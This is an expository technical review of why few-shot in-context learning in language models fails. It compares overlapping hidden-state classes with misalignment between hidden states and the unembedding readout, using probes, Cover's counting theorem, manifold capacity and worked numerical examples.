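# Why few-shot in-context learning fails: readout alignment or representational geometry

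## Few-shot learning from a prompt and two ways it can fail

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples or instructions in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. If the text lists a few film reviews with their sentiment and ends with an unlabelled review, the most likely next word is often the correct label, so the model works as a sentiment classifier although nobody trained it as one. Researchers call this few-shot learning. It became popular in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, largely because it lets people use a model for new tasks without retraining it.

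Few-shot learning is also unreliable. A few-shot prompt can classify nearly as well as a purpose-built system, yet do little better than chance when its examples are reordered. There are two main explanations. The model's internal vectors may already separate good reviews from bad ones, with the error arising in the last step, which turns those vectors into words. Or the vectors may not separate the reviews well, in which case no last step could recover the right answer.

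### One prompt, from text to label

A prompt that Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) use in *Calibrate Before Use* is short enough to follow all the way through a model:

> Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
>
> Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
>
> Input: Amazing. Sentiment:

The first two lines are demonstrations, each an input with its label. "Amazing." is the query, the new input that the model must label. The text ends right after a colon, so whatever the model writes next is its answer.

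The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and, through a mechanism called attention, the vectors of earlier tokens. Later tokens have no effect, so the vector for "Subpar" contains no information about "Amazing", which comes after it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state.

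Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Geometry of Prompting* that the model's output depends only on the last token's hidden state, which here is the one at the final colon. By the end, that vector must therefore contain everything relevant about the query and about the kind of answer the demonstrations call for. "Hidden state" without further qualification means this vector.

The last step is a multiplication. The unembedding, or readout, is a fixed matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-3. In the notation of Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, $h$ is the final hidden state and $E_v$ is the row for token $v$. The score of that token is the inner product $E_v \cdot h$, and its probability is

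$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(E_v \cdot h)}{\sum_{w} \exp(E_w \cdot h)}.$$

Two of these tokens matter here, "Positive" and "Negative". They are the label tokens, the ones that stand for the classes. "Positive" beats "Negative" exactly when

$$(E_{\text{Positive}} - E_{\text{Negative}}) \cdot h > 0.$$

The difference in brackets is the label direction. Although $h$ contains 4,096 numbers, the choice between the two labels depends only on the component of $h$ along that direction. The rest of the hidden state has no effect on the choice, however informative it is about the review.

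If we keep the two demonstrations and replace "Amazing." with each of a thousand other reviews, we get a thousand hidden states. We can picture these as points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, coloured by the true sentiment of the review. Linear separability is how well a flat boundary can divide the two colours. Researchers estimate it by training a linear probe, which is a simple linear classifier fitted to some of the hidden states using the true labels, and counting how often it is right on the rest. Yang and colleagues use a logistic classifier.

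A probe bypasses the unembedding. Both draw a flat boundary between "Positive" and "Negative", but training fixed the unembedding's boundary before the prompt was written, while the probe's boundary is fitted to these particular points. If the probe is much more accurate than the model's own answers, the hidden states contain a distinction that those answers don't reflect.

### Two ways to score the answer

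Suppose the most likely token after the prompt is "Great", with "Positive" less likely and "Negative" less likely still. Whether the model got this query right depends on the scoring rule.

One common rule takes the highest-scoring token in the whole vocabulary as the model's answer. Kirsanov and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use this rule. The answer is wrong if that token is not the correct label (or its first piece, where a label spans several tokens), even if the correct label outscores the other labels, so "Great" would count as an error. The other rule, used by Zhao and colleagues, compares only the label tokens and takes the highest-scoring one. Under this rule, the same hidden state yields a correct answer.

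Low accuracy means different things under the two scoring rules. With two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same label scores 50% under the labels-only rule. Under the whole-vocabulary rule, accuracy can drop to zero because the model may not produce a label at all. A poor score under that rule can therefore reflect wrong labels, outputs that aren't labels, or both, and only the wrong labels have to do with the label direction.

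The labels-only rule has its own problems. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave several models multiple-choice questions in twelve differently worded templates. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one benchmark ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.005. They varied the wording of the template but not the demonstrations, so the result does not explain away the effects of example order. However, it suggests some caution in attributing reported instability to the model.

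### What the early experiments found

Zhao and colleagues drew ten sets of four labelled sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review snippets, and tried every order of every set on a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters. Reordering the same examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Using up to sixteen examples did not reliably reduce this variation, and adding an example sometimes lowered accuracy. On DBPedia, a topic-classification task with 14 classes, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.

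They traced much of this to three biases towards particular answers.

- **Majority-label bias:** the model favours whichever label is most frequent in the prompt.
- **Recency bias:** it favours labels near the end. Three positive examples followed by a negative one made nearly 90% of the predictions negative.
- **Common-token bias:** it favours words that were common in its training text. On DBPedia, where the classes are equally frequent, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

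The prompt above also shows the effect. When "N/A" replaced "Amazing.", the query had no sentiment to classify, but GPT-3 still gave "Positive" 61.8% of the probability. Zhao and colleagues then used such empty queries to build a correction, the first of several calibration methods.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Good orders did not carry over between models. One that scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 scored 51.6% on the next size down. Larger models were less sensitive to order on some tasks but not on others. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the standard deviation across prompts was 0.6 points on SST-2, but 7.3 points on a task of telling subjective sentences from objective ones.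 With most of the prompts that failed, the model predicted one label far too often.

This is odd because good and bad runs use the same weights and test reviews, and in the reordering experiments even the same demonstrations. A model that reaches 93% with one order can evidently tell good reviews from bad, so something about the other order interferes.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the demonstrations with labels picked at random. They tested six language models, including GPT-3, each run in two ways, on up to 26 datasets, and performance fell by 0 to 5 points. This result makes it much harder to argue that the model simply learns the task from the demonstrations and that some arrangements teach it badly. Other changes hurt more. When the example inputs were unrelated sentences from another corpus, most of the set-ups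 lost between 3 and 16 points. When random English words replaced the labels, models that predict the label directly lost between 5 and 16. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out. Like Zhao and colleagues, they let the model choose only among the labels, so it could not fail by answering with an irrelevant word.

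Random labels are a mild corruption, though, because about half of them are correct by chance in a two-class task. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, flipped every label instead, and with eight demonstrations the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on SST-2 fell from 92.5% to 47.4%. Accuracy would have been near zero if the model had adopted the reversed labels, so it did not learn the new rule either. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, confirmed that random labels do little harm and then gave all eight demonstrations the same label, such as "cat". Six base models of up to 8 billion parameters then scored 12% or less on queries whose right answer was "dog". This is an extreme case of majority-label bias, and it occurs in models released several years after GPT-3.

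Newer models are more stable under more ordinary conditions. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested fifteen of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and others with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 2 points when the order of the examples varied, and about the same when the choice of examples varied. Unusual examples can still greatly reduce small models' accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations that were correctly labelled but reworded to reverse their sentiment. These lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on SST-2 from 98.2% to 66.0%, but barely affected the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5 models. Adding more demonstrations does not always make models more stable. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of order stays small in classification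 but grows with the number of examples when these contain worked reasoning.

### Representation quality and readout alignment

All of these experiments use only the model's prompts and output labels. In February 2025, Kirsanov and colleagues distinguished two internal requirements for accurate classification. The first is representation quality, meaning that the hidden states of different classes lie far enough apart for some boundary to separate them. The second is readout alignment, meaning that the direction that best separates the classes agrees with the directions the unembedding uses. Low accuracy can come from a failure of either.

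A toy example shows why we cannot distinguish the two failures from the model's output labels alone. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates instead of 4,096, and the label direction runs along the first, so the model answers "Positive" whenever the first coordinate is above zero. If the prompt places good reviews around (3, 1) and bad reviews around (3, −1), the model labels every review "Positive", and its accuracy on a balanced test is 50%. This is a failure of alignment, because the classes are perfectly separable and a probe on the second coordinate classifies every review correctly. Now suppose the prompt scatters both good and bad reviews over the same small patch around (3, 0). The model's labels and accuracy are unchanged, but no straight line does any better, so this is a failure of geometry. The surplus of one label that Lu and colleagues saw in failing prompts is equally consistent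 with both cases.

The two explanations predict different results from a linear probe. If the readout is misaligned, probe accuracy should be about as high for the worst order of the demonstrations as for the best, even though the model's own accuracy varies. A new linear classifier trained on the failing prompt's hidden states should then recover most of the accuracy lost at the unembedding. If the representations are poor, probe accuracy should fall along with the model's. A new linear classifier would then help little, and a fix would have to change the hidden states themselves, for instance through better demonstrations.

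"Readout alignment" is a slightly misleading name for the first kind of failure. The unembedding matrix is the same for every prompt, and reordering the examples changes only the hidden states. So under the alignment explanation too, good and bad prompts differ in their hidden states, specifically in where the classes lie relative to the fixed matrix rather than in whether they are distinct. This explanation also covers the stray answer "Great" when the whole vocabulary is scored, since the two classes may be well separated, and even on the correct sides of the label boundary, while a third token outscores both labels.

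Both explanations can hold at once. A prompt can leave the class representations partly overlapping and also poorly aligned with the unembedding. Each problem then causes some of the errors, and the proportions may well differ across tasks and models.

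## How separability and readout alignment are defined and measured

We have to measure separability and readout alignment in the same units to tell how many of a model's errors come from overlapping classes and how many from a poorly aligned readout. For tasks with two labels, Yang and colleagues express separability as a share of queries, so it can be compared directly with accuracy.

### A ceiling on accuracy

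Take $n$ queries with final hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, some of class A and some of class B, and pick any vector $u$ of length 1. Label a query A if $u \cdot h_i \ge 0$ and B otherwise. Yang and colleagues define $S(u)$ as the share of queries that this rule labels correctly:

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\#\{i \in A : u \cdot h_i \ge 0\} + \#\{i \in B : u \cdot h_i < 0\}\Big).$$

The rule's boundary is flat, passes through the origin, and is perpendicular to $u$. The maximum separability, $S^*$, is the highest value of $S(u)$ over all directions. This maximum exists because the $n$ hidden states divide the possible directions into a finite number of regions, and $S(u)$ is constant within each region because no query changes sides there.

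The model's own choice between the two labels is one of these rules. It uses the label direction, which we can scale to length 1 and call $\ell$. Yang and colleagues' theorem states that

$$\text{Acc} \le S^*,$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy under the whole-vocabulary rule.

If the model answers a query correctly, the right label has outscored every other token, including the other label. The query is then on the correct side along $\ell$, so $\text{Acc} \le S(\ell)$. (The printed proof reverses this inequality, but the conclusion holds.) $S^*$ is the maximum over a set of directions that includes $\ell$, so $S(\ell) \le S^*$. Accuracy equals $S^*$ if the label direction is also the best direction and no third token ever outscores both labels.

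Yang and colleagues stop at the inequality, but the two steps of the proof also yield an exact breakdown of the errors. The breakdown isn't in their paper. It comes from adding and subtracting $S^*$ and $S(\ell)$:

$$1 - \text{Acc} = \underbrace{(1 - S^*)}_{\text{geometry}} + \underbrace{(S^* - S(\ell))}_{\text{direction}} + \underbrace{(S(\ell) - \text{Acc})}_{\text{stray token}}.$$

The error has three parts, none of which can be negative. The geometry error is the share of queries that even the best boundary gets wrong. The direction error is the accuracy lost by using the label direction instead of the best direction. The stray-token error is the share of queries where the right label scores higher than the wrong one but some other token scores higher than both. The direction and stray-token errors are both failures of readout alignment.

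The stray-token error is always zero under the labels-only rule. *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, allowing only "0" and "1" as answers. Its experiments therefore leave less room for alignment failures than the whole-vocabulary experiments of Kirsanov and colleagues and Yang and colleagues.

### An example with four hidden states

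Suppose class A has the hidden states (1, 2) and (−1, 2), class B has (1, −2) and (−1, −2), and the label direction is (1, 0). The model's choice then depends only on the first coordinate, which is positive for one state of each class and negative for the other, so half of the answers are right and $S(\ell)$ is 50%. The direction (0, 1) would get all four right, so $S^*$ is 100% and all of the error is direction error.

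We can repair this in two ways. First, we can turn the readout to (1, 1). The scores are then 3 and 1 for class A and −1 and −3 for class B, so accuracy rises to 100%. Second, we can keep the original readout and shift class A by +2 and class B by −2 along the first axis. This moves class A to (3, 2) and (1, 2) and class B to (−1, −2) and (−3, −2). The first coordinates match the four scores above, and accuracy is again 100%.

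That the numbers agree is no accident. The shift adds each state's second coordinate to its first, which is a linear map. If $M$ is any linear map applied to the hidden states just before the readout, then

$$\ell \cdot (Mh) = (M^{\top}\ell) \cdot h,$$

so changing the states by $M$ has the same effect on the scores as changing the readout by $M^{\top}$. A large direction error therefore shows that the hidden states and the unembedding don't match, without showing which of them ought to change.

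We can extend the repaired example with a third token, "Great". Every hidden state gets a third coordinate equal to 1, and the unembedding rows are (½, 0, 0) and (−½, 0, 0) for the two labels and (0, 0, 10) for "Great". The label direction is still the first axis. "Great" always scores 10, while neither label ever scores more than 1.5, so accuracy over the whole vocabulary is 0%. But the right label outscores the wrong one for all four queries, so all of the error is now stray-token error, and it disappears if we compare only the labels.

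Both kinds of error can occur together. If class B's state at (1, −2) in the original four-state example moves to (1, 2), where class A already has a state, no boundary can classify both correctly. $S^*$ falls to 75%, while accuracy along the label direction stays at 50%, so the geometry error and the direction error are 25 points each. Turning the readout to (1, 1) removes only the direction error and raises accuracy to 75%.

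### A wrong threshold is not a wrong direction

The definition of $S(u)$ fixes the threshold at zero. This matches the model, which picks the label with the higher score, but it can make one kind of failure look like another.

Suppose the states of class A lie around (3, 1) and those of class B around (1, 1), with the label direction again at (1, 0). Every first coordinate is positive, so the model always answers A and gets 50% accuracy. The label direction is fine, since a cut at 2 instead of 0 would separate the classes perfectly. But the three-part split counts the loss as direction error, because another direction, (1, −2), separates the classes with a cut at zero. This works because the second coordinate is the same for every state, so its weight acts as an adjustable threshold. If we drop that coordinate, the states lie around 3 and 1 on a line and no cut at zero separates them, so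 the same failure counts as geometry error.

We can avoid the confusion by letting the threshold vary. Write $S(u, t)$ for the share of queries labelled correctly when the cut is at $t$, and $\bar S$ for the maximum over all directions and thresholds. Then

$$1 - \text{Acc} = \underbrace{(1 - \bar S)}_{\text{geometry}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar S - \max_t S(\ell, t)\big)}_{\text{direction}} + \underbrace{\big(\max_t S(\ell, t) - S(\ell, 0)\big)}_{\text{threshold}} + \underbrace{\big(S(\ell, 0) - \text{Acc}\big)}_{\text{stray token}},$$

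and again no part can be negative.

A threshold error makes the model predict one label too often, as Zhao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues saw with many failing prompts. It is also the easiest error to fix. Zhao and colleagues divide each label's probability by a constant, which moves the threshold by a fixed amount and leaves the direction unchanged. If such a correction works, the label direction was already good.

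### Why the ceiling is usually 100%

A more serious problem with $S^*$ is that it is the best score on the same queries for which we want to know the ceiling, and that score is nearly always perfect in a space with thousands of dimensions.

To see why, suppose the hidden states are linearly independent, meaning that no state is a weighted sum of the others. Let $y_i = 1$ for queries of class A and $y_i = -1$ for class B. Finding a vector $u$ with $u \cdot h_i = y_i$ for every query means solving $n$ equations in $d \ge n$ unknowns. Because the states are linearly independent, a solution exists whatever the $y_i$ are. Some direction would therefore separate the two classes perfectly even if we labeled each review by coin toss.

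What happens with more points than dimensions is the subject of a counting argument that the engineer Thomas Cover made famous. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of the $2^n$ ways of labelling $n$ points a flat boundary through the origin can produce. Call this number $C(n, d)$. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Take a separable labelling of $n$ points and add one more point. If some separating boundary passes through the new point, we can tilt that boundary slightly to put the point in either class, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to just one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(n, d-1)$ labellings give rise to two. Hence

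$$C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1), \qquad C(n, d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

For $n \le d$ the sum equals $2^n$, so every labelling is separable (*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, 2026). At $n = 2d$ exactly half of them are. In high dimensions, the separable fraction falls abruptly around $n = 2d$. With 4,096 dimensions, a normal approximation that Orhan gives implies that about 98% of labellings are separable for 8,000 points, but only about 1% for 8,400.

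The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that points drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution that extends in every direction satisfy this with probability one. Structured data may not, and *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that fewer labellings are then separable and the exact number is harder to find. In the four-state example, the four points in two dimensions would have 8 separable labellings out of 16 if they were in general position, but they form two pairs of exact opposites. Only 4 labellings are separable, because a boundary through the origin always puts opposite points on different sides.

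Hidden states also have plenty of structure, but $S^*$ is still uninformative, because tiny irregularities are enough to make the vectors linearly independent and $S^*$ doesn't depend on the width of the gap between the classes. Kirsanov and colleagues tested 500 sentences on a model with 4,096 dimensions. Yang and colleagues used at most 1,000 queries per dataset, and even their smallest model has 2,048 dimensions. In both studies $S^*$ would almost certainly be 100% for any labels at all, so the theorem would show only that accuracy is at most 100%. This is a better reason not to compute $S^*$ than the one Yang and colleagues give, which is that there are infinitely many directions to search. With so few queries, solving one system of linear equations would be enough.

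### Testing on held-out queries

The remedy is to test the boundary only on queries that weren't used to fit it, which is how a linear probe's accuracy is measured. If the labels are random, a boundary that classifies every training query correctly gets about 50% of the other queries right.

In his report, Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some of the boundaries that fit the training points put it in one class and others put it in the other. With no more training points than dimensions, every new point in general position is ambiguous, so a perfect fit by itself determines nothing about new queries. Cover explicitly leaves out of his analysis that points of the same class may bunch together and that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. A probe trained on a few hundred hidden states in thousands of dimensions can classify held-out states well only because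 of such regularities, so its held-out accuracy is much better evidence of class structure than $S^*$.

Using an estimate of $S^*$ makes the split inexact, and a part can come out negative. A probe trained on too few queries may do worse than the label direction itself, even though a better boundary exists. With 500 held-out queries and a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so small gaps between a probe and the model may be due to chance.

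Yang and colleagues call held-out probe accuracy the separability score. They train the probe, a logistic classifier, on half of the hidden states using scikit-learn's default settings. With these settings, the classifier also fits a threshold, so the score corresponds to $\bar S$ rather than $S^*$.

With more than two labels, they train a probe for every pair of classes and average the results. A generalised version of their theorem justifies this by showing that accuracy can't exceed the average of the pairwise ceilings, weighted by class size. But the bound is loose. If five equally common classes are indistinguishable, pairwise probes score about 50%, while the model's expected accuracy on the five-way choice is at most 20%. So when there are several classes, we can't treat the gap between a pairwise probe score and ordinary accuracy as alignment error.

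Probe accuracy also stops rising once a clear gap separates the classes, so a study that reports only probe accuracy can miss changes in separability. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) had a model solve nested true-or-false expressions step by step and measured how well its hidden states separated the two possible results of each step. Probe accuracy for a finished step stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two, but manifold capacity, a more graded measure of separability, fell close to its random baseline.

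### Measures of alignment

Logit-lens accuracy is the simplest alignment measure. Researchers apply the unembedding to the hidden states of an intermediate layer, skipping all later layers, and count how often the top token is the correct label. Yang and colleagues call the result output alignment. The name is a little misleading, because the measure reflects every source of error, including overlapping classes as well as a wrong direction. At the last layer it equals the model's accuracy by definition, so a perfect correlation between the two there would not support either explanation. The measure can also stay at zero even as the hidden states improve along the label direction, because some other token still ranks first every time.

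Yang and colleagues therefore add several scores for the label direction alone.

**Singular alignment** measures how closely the label direction matches the directions in which the hidden states vary most. Singular value decomposition of the states, after subtracting their mean, gives the two directions of greatest spread. The score is the larger of their cosines with the label direction, ignoring sign. It ranges from 0 to 1, and an arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.02. Finding the directions of greatest spread doesn't require the true labels, so the score can be high even when the answers are useless. For example, the hidden states might vary most with the length of the review, and the label direction might align with that variation.

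**Variance-based alignment** is the share of the total variance that lies along the label direction. Like the previous score, it would not change if the model swapped its labels and got every answer wrong.

**Mean-based alignment** does use the true labels. It takes the difference between the two class averages along the label direction and divides it by the typical spread within a class along that direction:

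$$\frac{\ell \cdot (\mu_A - \mu_B)}{\sqrt{\text{average within-class variance along } \ell}},$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the class averages. If both classes have bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a score of 2 allows 84% accuracy at the best threshold and a score of 4 allows 98%. The score has no upper limit, so it can go on rising long after accuracy has stopped. It also doesn't depend on where the threshold is. The example with class A around 3 and class B around 1 can have a very high mean-based score and still produce 50% accuracy.

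Yang and colleagues multiply the variance-based and mean-based scores and call the product composite alignment. It is high only when the label direction both separates the classes and accounts for much of the variation.

### Measures of geometry

The remaining measures describe the class manifolds, the clouds of hidden states that belong to each class. None of them involves the unembedding.

Dimension usually means the participation ratio. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances of a cloud along its principal axes, the ratio is

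$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals $k$ when the variance is spread evenly over $k$ axes, and 1 when all of it lies along a single axis. Kirsanov and colleagues compute the ratio for each class separately and average the results. Yang and colleagues compute it once for all classes together and call it the effective dimension. The two measures can change independently, since two compact classes may lie close together or far apart. The ratio also can't exceed the number of hidden states used to compute it, so with Kirsanov and colleagues' 100 test sentences per class, it is at most 100, however complicated the underlying manifold is.

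The radius describes how far a class spreads. Kirsanov and colleagues measure it as the greatest distance between any two hidden states in the class, so a single outlier can determine it. Doubling the length of every hidden state would also double this radius without making the classes harder to separate. Xiong and colleagues divide the radius by the class's distance from the overall centre, so rescaling the states does not change the result. They also base radius and dimension on anchor points, the parts of a class that constrain where a boundary can go.

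Manifold capacity combines the size, dimension and arrangement of manifolds in one number. It extends Cover's count of separable labellings from single points to clouds of points, where every point in a cloud must fall on the same side of the boundary. For single points, half of all labellings are separable when there are two points per dimension, and *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) describes this ratio as the capacity of a linear classifier.

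Kirsanov and colleagues explain the measurement as a thought experiment. Project all the hidden states onto a random subspace with only a few dimensions, and check whether a flat boundary still separates one class from all the others without error. In very few dimensions it almost never does, and with enough dimensions it almost always does. Let $D^*$ be the number of dimensions at which success switches from unlikely to likely. With $P$ classes, the capacity is

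$$\alpha = \frac{P}{D^*}.$$

Five classes that need 50 dimensions to be separable have a capacity of 0.1, and if 25 dimensions are enough, the capacity is 0.2. Tight, well-separated clouds stay separable when projected onto far fewer dimensions, but clouds that are barely separated don't, even though $S^*$ would be 100% in both cases.

Chun and colleagues compute the required number of dimensions directly from the hidden states and their labels, without training a classifier or splitting the data into training and test sets. This avoids the arbitrary choices that go into a probe, but it makes capacity a property of the particular sample, with a floor that depends on the sample's size. If the hidden states contain no information about the class and point evenly in all directions, Cover's count implies that $D^*$ is about half the number of states. The capacity is then roughly 0.016 for Chun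 and colleagues' 256 expressions and 0.02 for Kirsanov and colleagues' 500 sentences in five classes. Capacities from studies with different sample sizes are therefore hard to compare, and a value near the floor may reflect no separability at all. Because the definition requires perfect separation, a few ambiguous or mislabelled reviews can also lower the capacity considerably while barely affecting a probe.

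The studies also treat the threshold differently. Kirsanov and colleagues and Chun and colleagues both define a boundary that passes through the origin. Xiong and colleagues first move the overall mean to the origin, then add a free offset.

Finally, Xiong and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio. It comes from a theory of learning a class from $m$ labelled examples, and they set $m = 1$. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread within a class. When both classes have the same total variance, their formula reduces to

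$$\text{SNR} = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{D} + \Delta^2\,(c_A + c_B) + s}}.$$

Here $D$ is the average participation ratio of the two classes, $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the shares of each class's variance that lie along the line joining the class averages, and $s$ measures how much the two classes vary in the same directions. The ratio is high when the averages are far apart and the variation within each class is mostly perpendicular to the line between them. Other things being equal, a larger $D$ reduces the noise because it spreads random differences between examples over more directions. In manifold capacity theory, however, a larger dimension makes classes harder to separate. We therefore cannot tell from a change in dimension alone whether the geometry has improved.

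The four-state example shows how differently these measures can respond. The table includes the original states, the shifted states, and the original states rotated clockwise by a quarter turn, which moves class A to (2, −1) and (2, 1) and class B to (−2, −1) and (−2, 1). We compute the capacities with Chun and colleagues' formula. They are far higher than in any real model because the example has so few points.

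| Measure | Original | Rotated | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy along the label direction | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum separability $S^*$ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Singular alignment | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Variance-based alignment | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Mean-based alignment | 0 | infinite | 4 |
| Radius of each class (greatest distance) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Participation ratio of each class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
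| Participation ratio of all states | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Manifold capacity | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 5.7 | 5.7 | 2.7 |

Rotation raises accuracy from 50% to 100% without changing any geometry measure. This is the purest case of an alignment failure, and the pattern to look for in real models is a change in accuracy without a change in capacity. Singular alignment does not detect the improvement at all, but the two-dimensional example exaggerates this flaw because the two directions of greatest spread are the only directions.

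The shift repairs the same alignment failure, but it also changes how the two classes lie relative to each other. Capacity rises because the states of each class now lie within a narrower angle as seen from the origin. The signal-to-noise ratio is cut in half because half of the variance within each class now runs along the line between the class averages, where none of it did before.

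## The case that the readout is the bottleneck

Two groups argue that few-shot prompts fail mainly because the unembedding makes poor use of hidden states that already separate the classes. Kirsanov and colleagues found that good and bad sets of demonstrations produced very different accuracy but almost the same manifold capacity. Yang and colleagues tracked separability and alignment across the layers of seven models and found that accuracy rose and fell with alignment.

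### Good and bad prompts with the same capacity

Kirsanov and colleagues wanted sentences that they could classify in several unrelated ways. No existing dataset had enough, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, write new ones. Each sentence has one of five sentiments (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise), one of five topics, such as health or sports, and one of five intents, such as literal or sarcastic. For example, a sentence about an old printer that suddenly starts working is labeled surprise, technology and humorous. They set aside 500 sentences as a pool of demonstrations and tested on another 500, with 100 in each class. Most of the experiments use the sentiment task.

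The main model was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has no extra training in following instructions. Each prompt contained 1 to 40 demonstrations, spread as evenly as possible over the five labels. Each demonstration had "Text:" and a sentence, then "Category:" and the label. For a given number of demonstrations, Kirsanov and colleagues drew many random sets and compared the model's accuracy with each set to the capacity of the hidden states that set produced.

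With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6 depending on which sentences were in the prompt, but capacity at the final layer barely changed, as the alignment explanation predicts. The five best and five worst sets of demonstrations also had nearly identical capacity profiles throughout the network.

A lack of capacity is unlikely to be what held the worst runs back, even though equal capacities alone could mean that the classes overlapped badly in every run. The hidden states in the worst runs had clearly higher capacity than those from a prompt that contained only a written instruction, yet the model classified the sentences far better with the instruction than in those runs.

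However, the comparison between the best and worst sets covers only one model and one task, with synthetic sentences. Kirsanov and colleagues repeated their single-task experiments with Gemma-2-2B and on two public datasets, AG News (news stories on four topics) and TREC (questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for), with about 65 items per class. The figures for these datasets show how accuracy and capacity change with the number of demonstrations, but don't repeat the comparison between the best and worst sets.

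### Instructions and soft prompts

The instruction described the task as text classification and listed the five categories, but gave no examples. The model was more accurate with this instruction than with up to five demonstrations, even though the demonstrations produced higher capacity. With more than five demonstrations, the model was more accurate than with the instruction, and its accuracy soon levelled off. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the instruction produces hidden states that match the unembedding well, while a few demonstrations produce better-separated classes that the unembedding doesn't use properly.

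Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, found a similar mismatch with other measures. For Llama-3.2-1B on SST-2, they measured how much of the variance in the hidden states lies along the single strongest direction, and how much lies in a small subspace relevant to the task. Eight demonstrations changed the hidden states considerably. An instruction clearly raised accuracy but left both measures almost the same as with no prompt, even when it named the permitted labels. Neither measure directly tests separability, but the result makes it more plausible that a prompt can improve the answers without reorganising the classes.

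The other comparison uses soft prompts, which are short sequences of vectors placed in front of the input where words would normally go. Researchers adjust these vectors by gradient descent until the model gives the right labels, without changing the model's weights. Kirsanov and colleagues trained soft prompts of 1 to 20 vectors, with thirty passes through the training sentences. The soft prompts consistently outperformed demonstrations, and their length made no significant difference. Yet the final capacity was lower with soft prompts than with demonstrations, though higher than with the instruction.

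In both comparisons, the prompt with the more separable classes was less accurate. Soft prompts have an advantage because their training directly rewards hidden states that give the right token a high score. But capacity in the later layers also rose substantially during training, so the geometry improved too. The soft prompts also had 500 labelled sentences to learn from, while the demonstration prompts had at most 40. Higher capacity therefore doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, but we can't tell how much of the soft prompts' lead came from alignment.

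### Separability rises first and alignment later

Yang and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They used six datasets: SST-2, TREC, SUBJ (telling subjective sentences from objective ones), and SNLI, RTE and CB (judging whether one statement follows from another). Prompts had eight randomly chosen demonstrations unless the experiment varied this. At every layer, they trained a probe on the hidden states and computed the alignment measures.

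When the prompt includes demonstrations, the layers fall into two phases. In the early layers, separability rises quickly while the alignment of the label direction stays low. Then separability levels off, and all the measures of directional alignment rise sharply at about the same layer. The effective dimension of the hidden states grows during the first phase and shrinks during the second, as more of the variation concentrates along a few directions. Without demonstrations, the effective dimension keeps growing and alignment rises much less. All seven models show this pattern.

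Yang and colleagues also used the unembedding to translate the strongest directions of variation into words. On SST-2, the words at layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama2-70B were unrelated to the labels, but at layer 21 "negative" ranked second. Logit-lens accuracy rose along with the directional measures, then dropped slightly in the last few layers, where label-related directions weakened and irrelevant ones returned. Just before answering, the model therefore loses some of the alignment that its middle layers built up.

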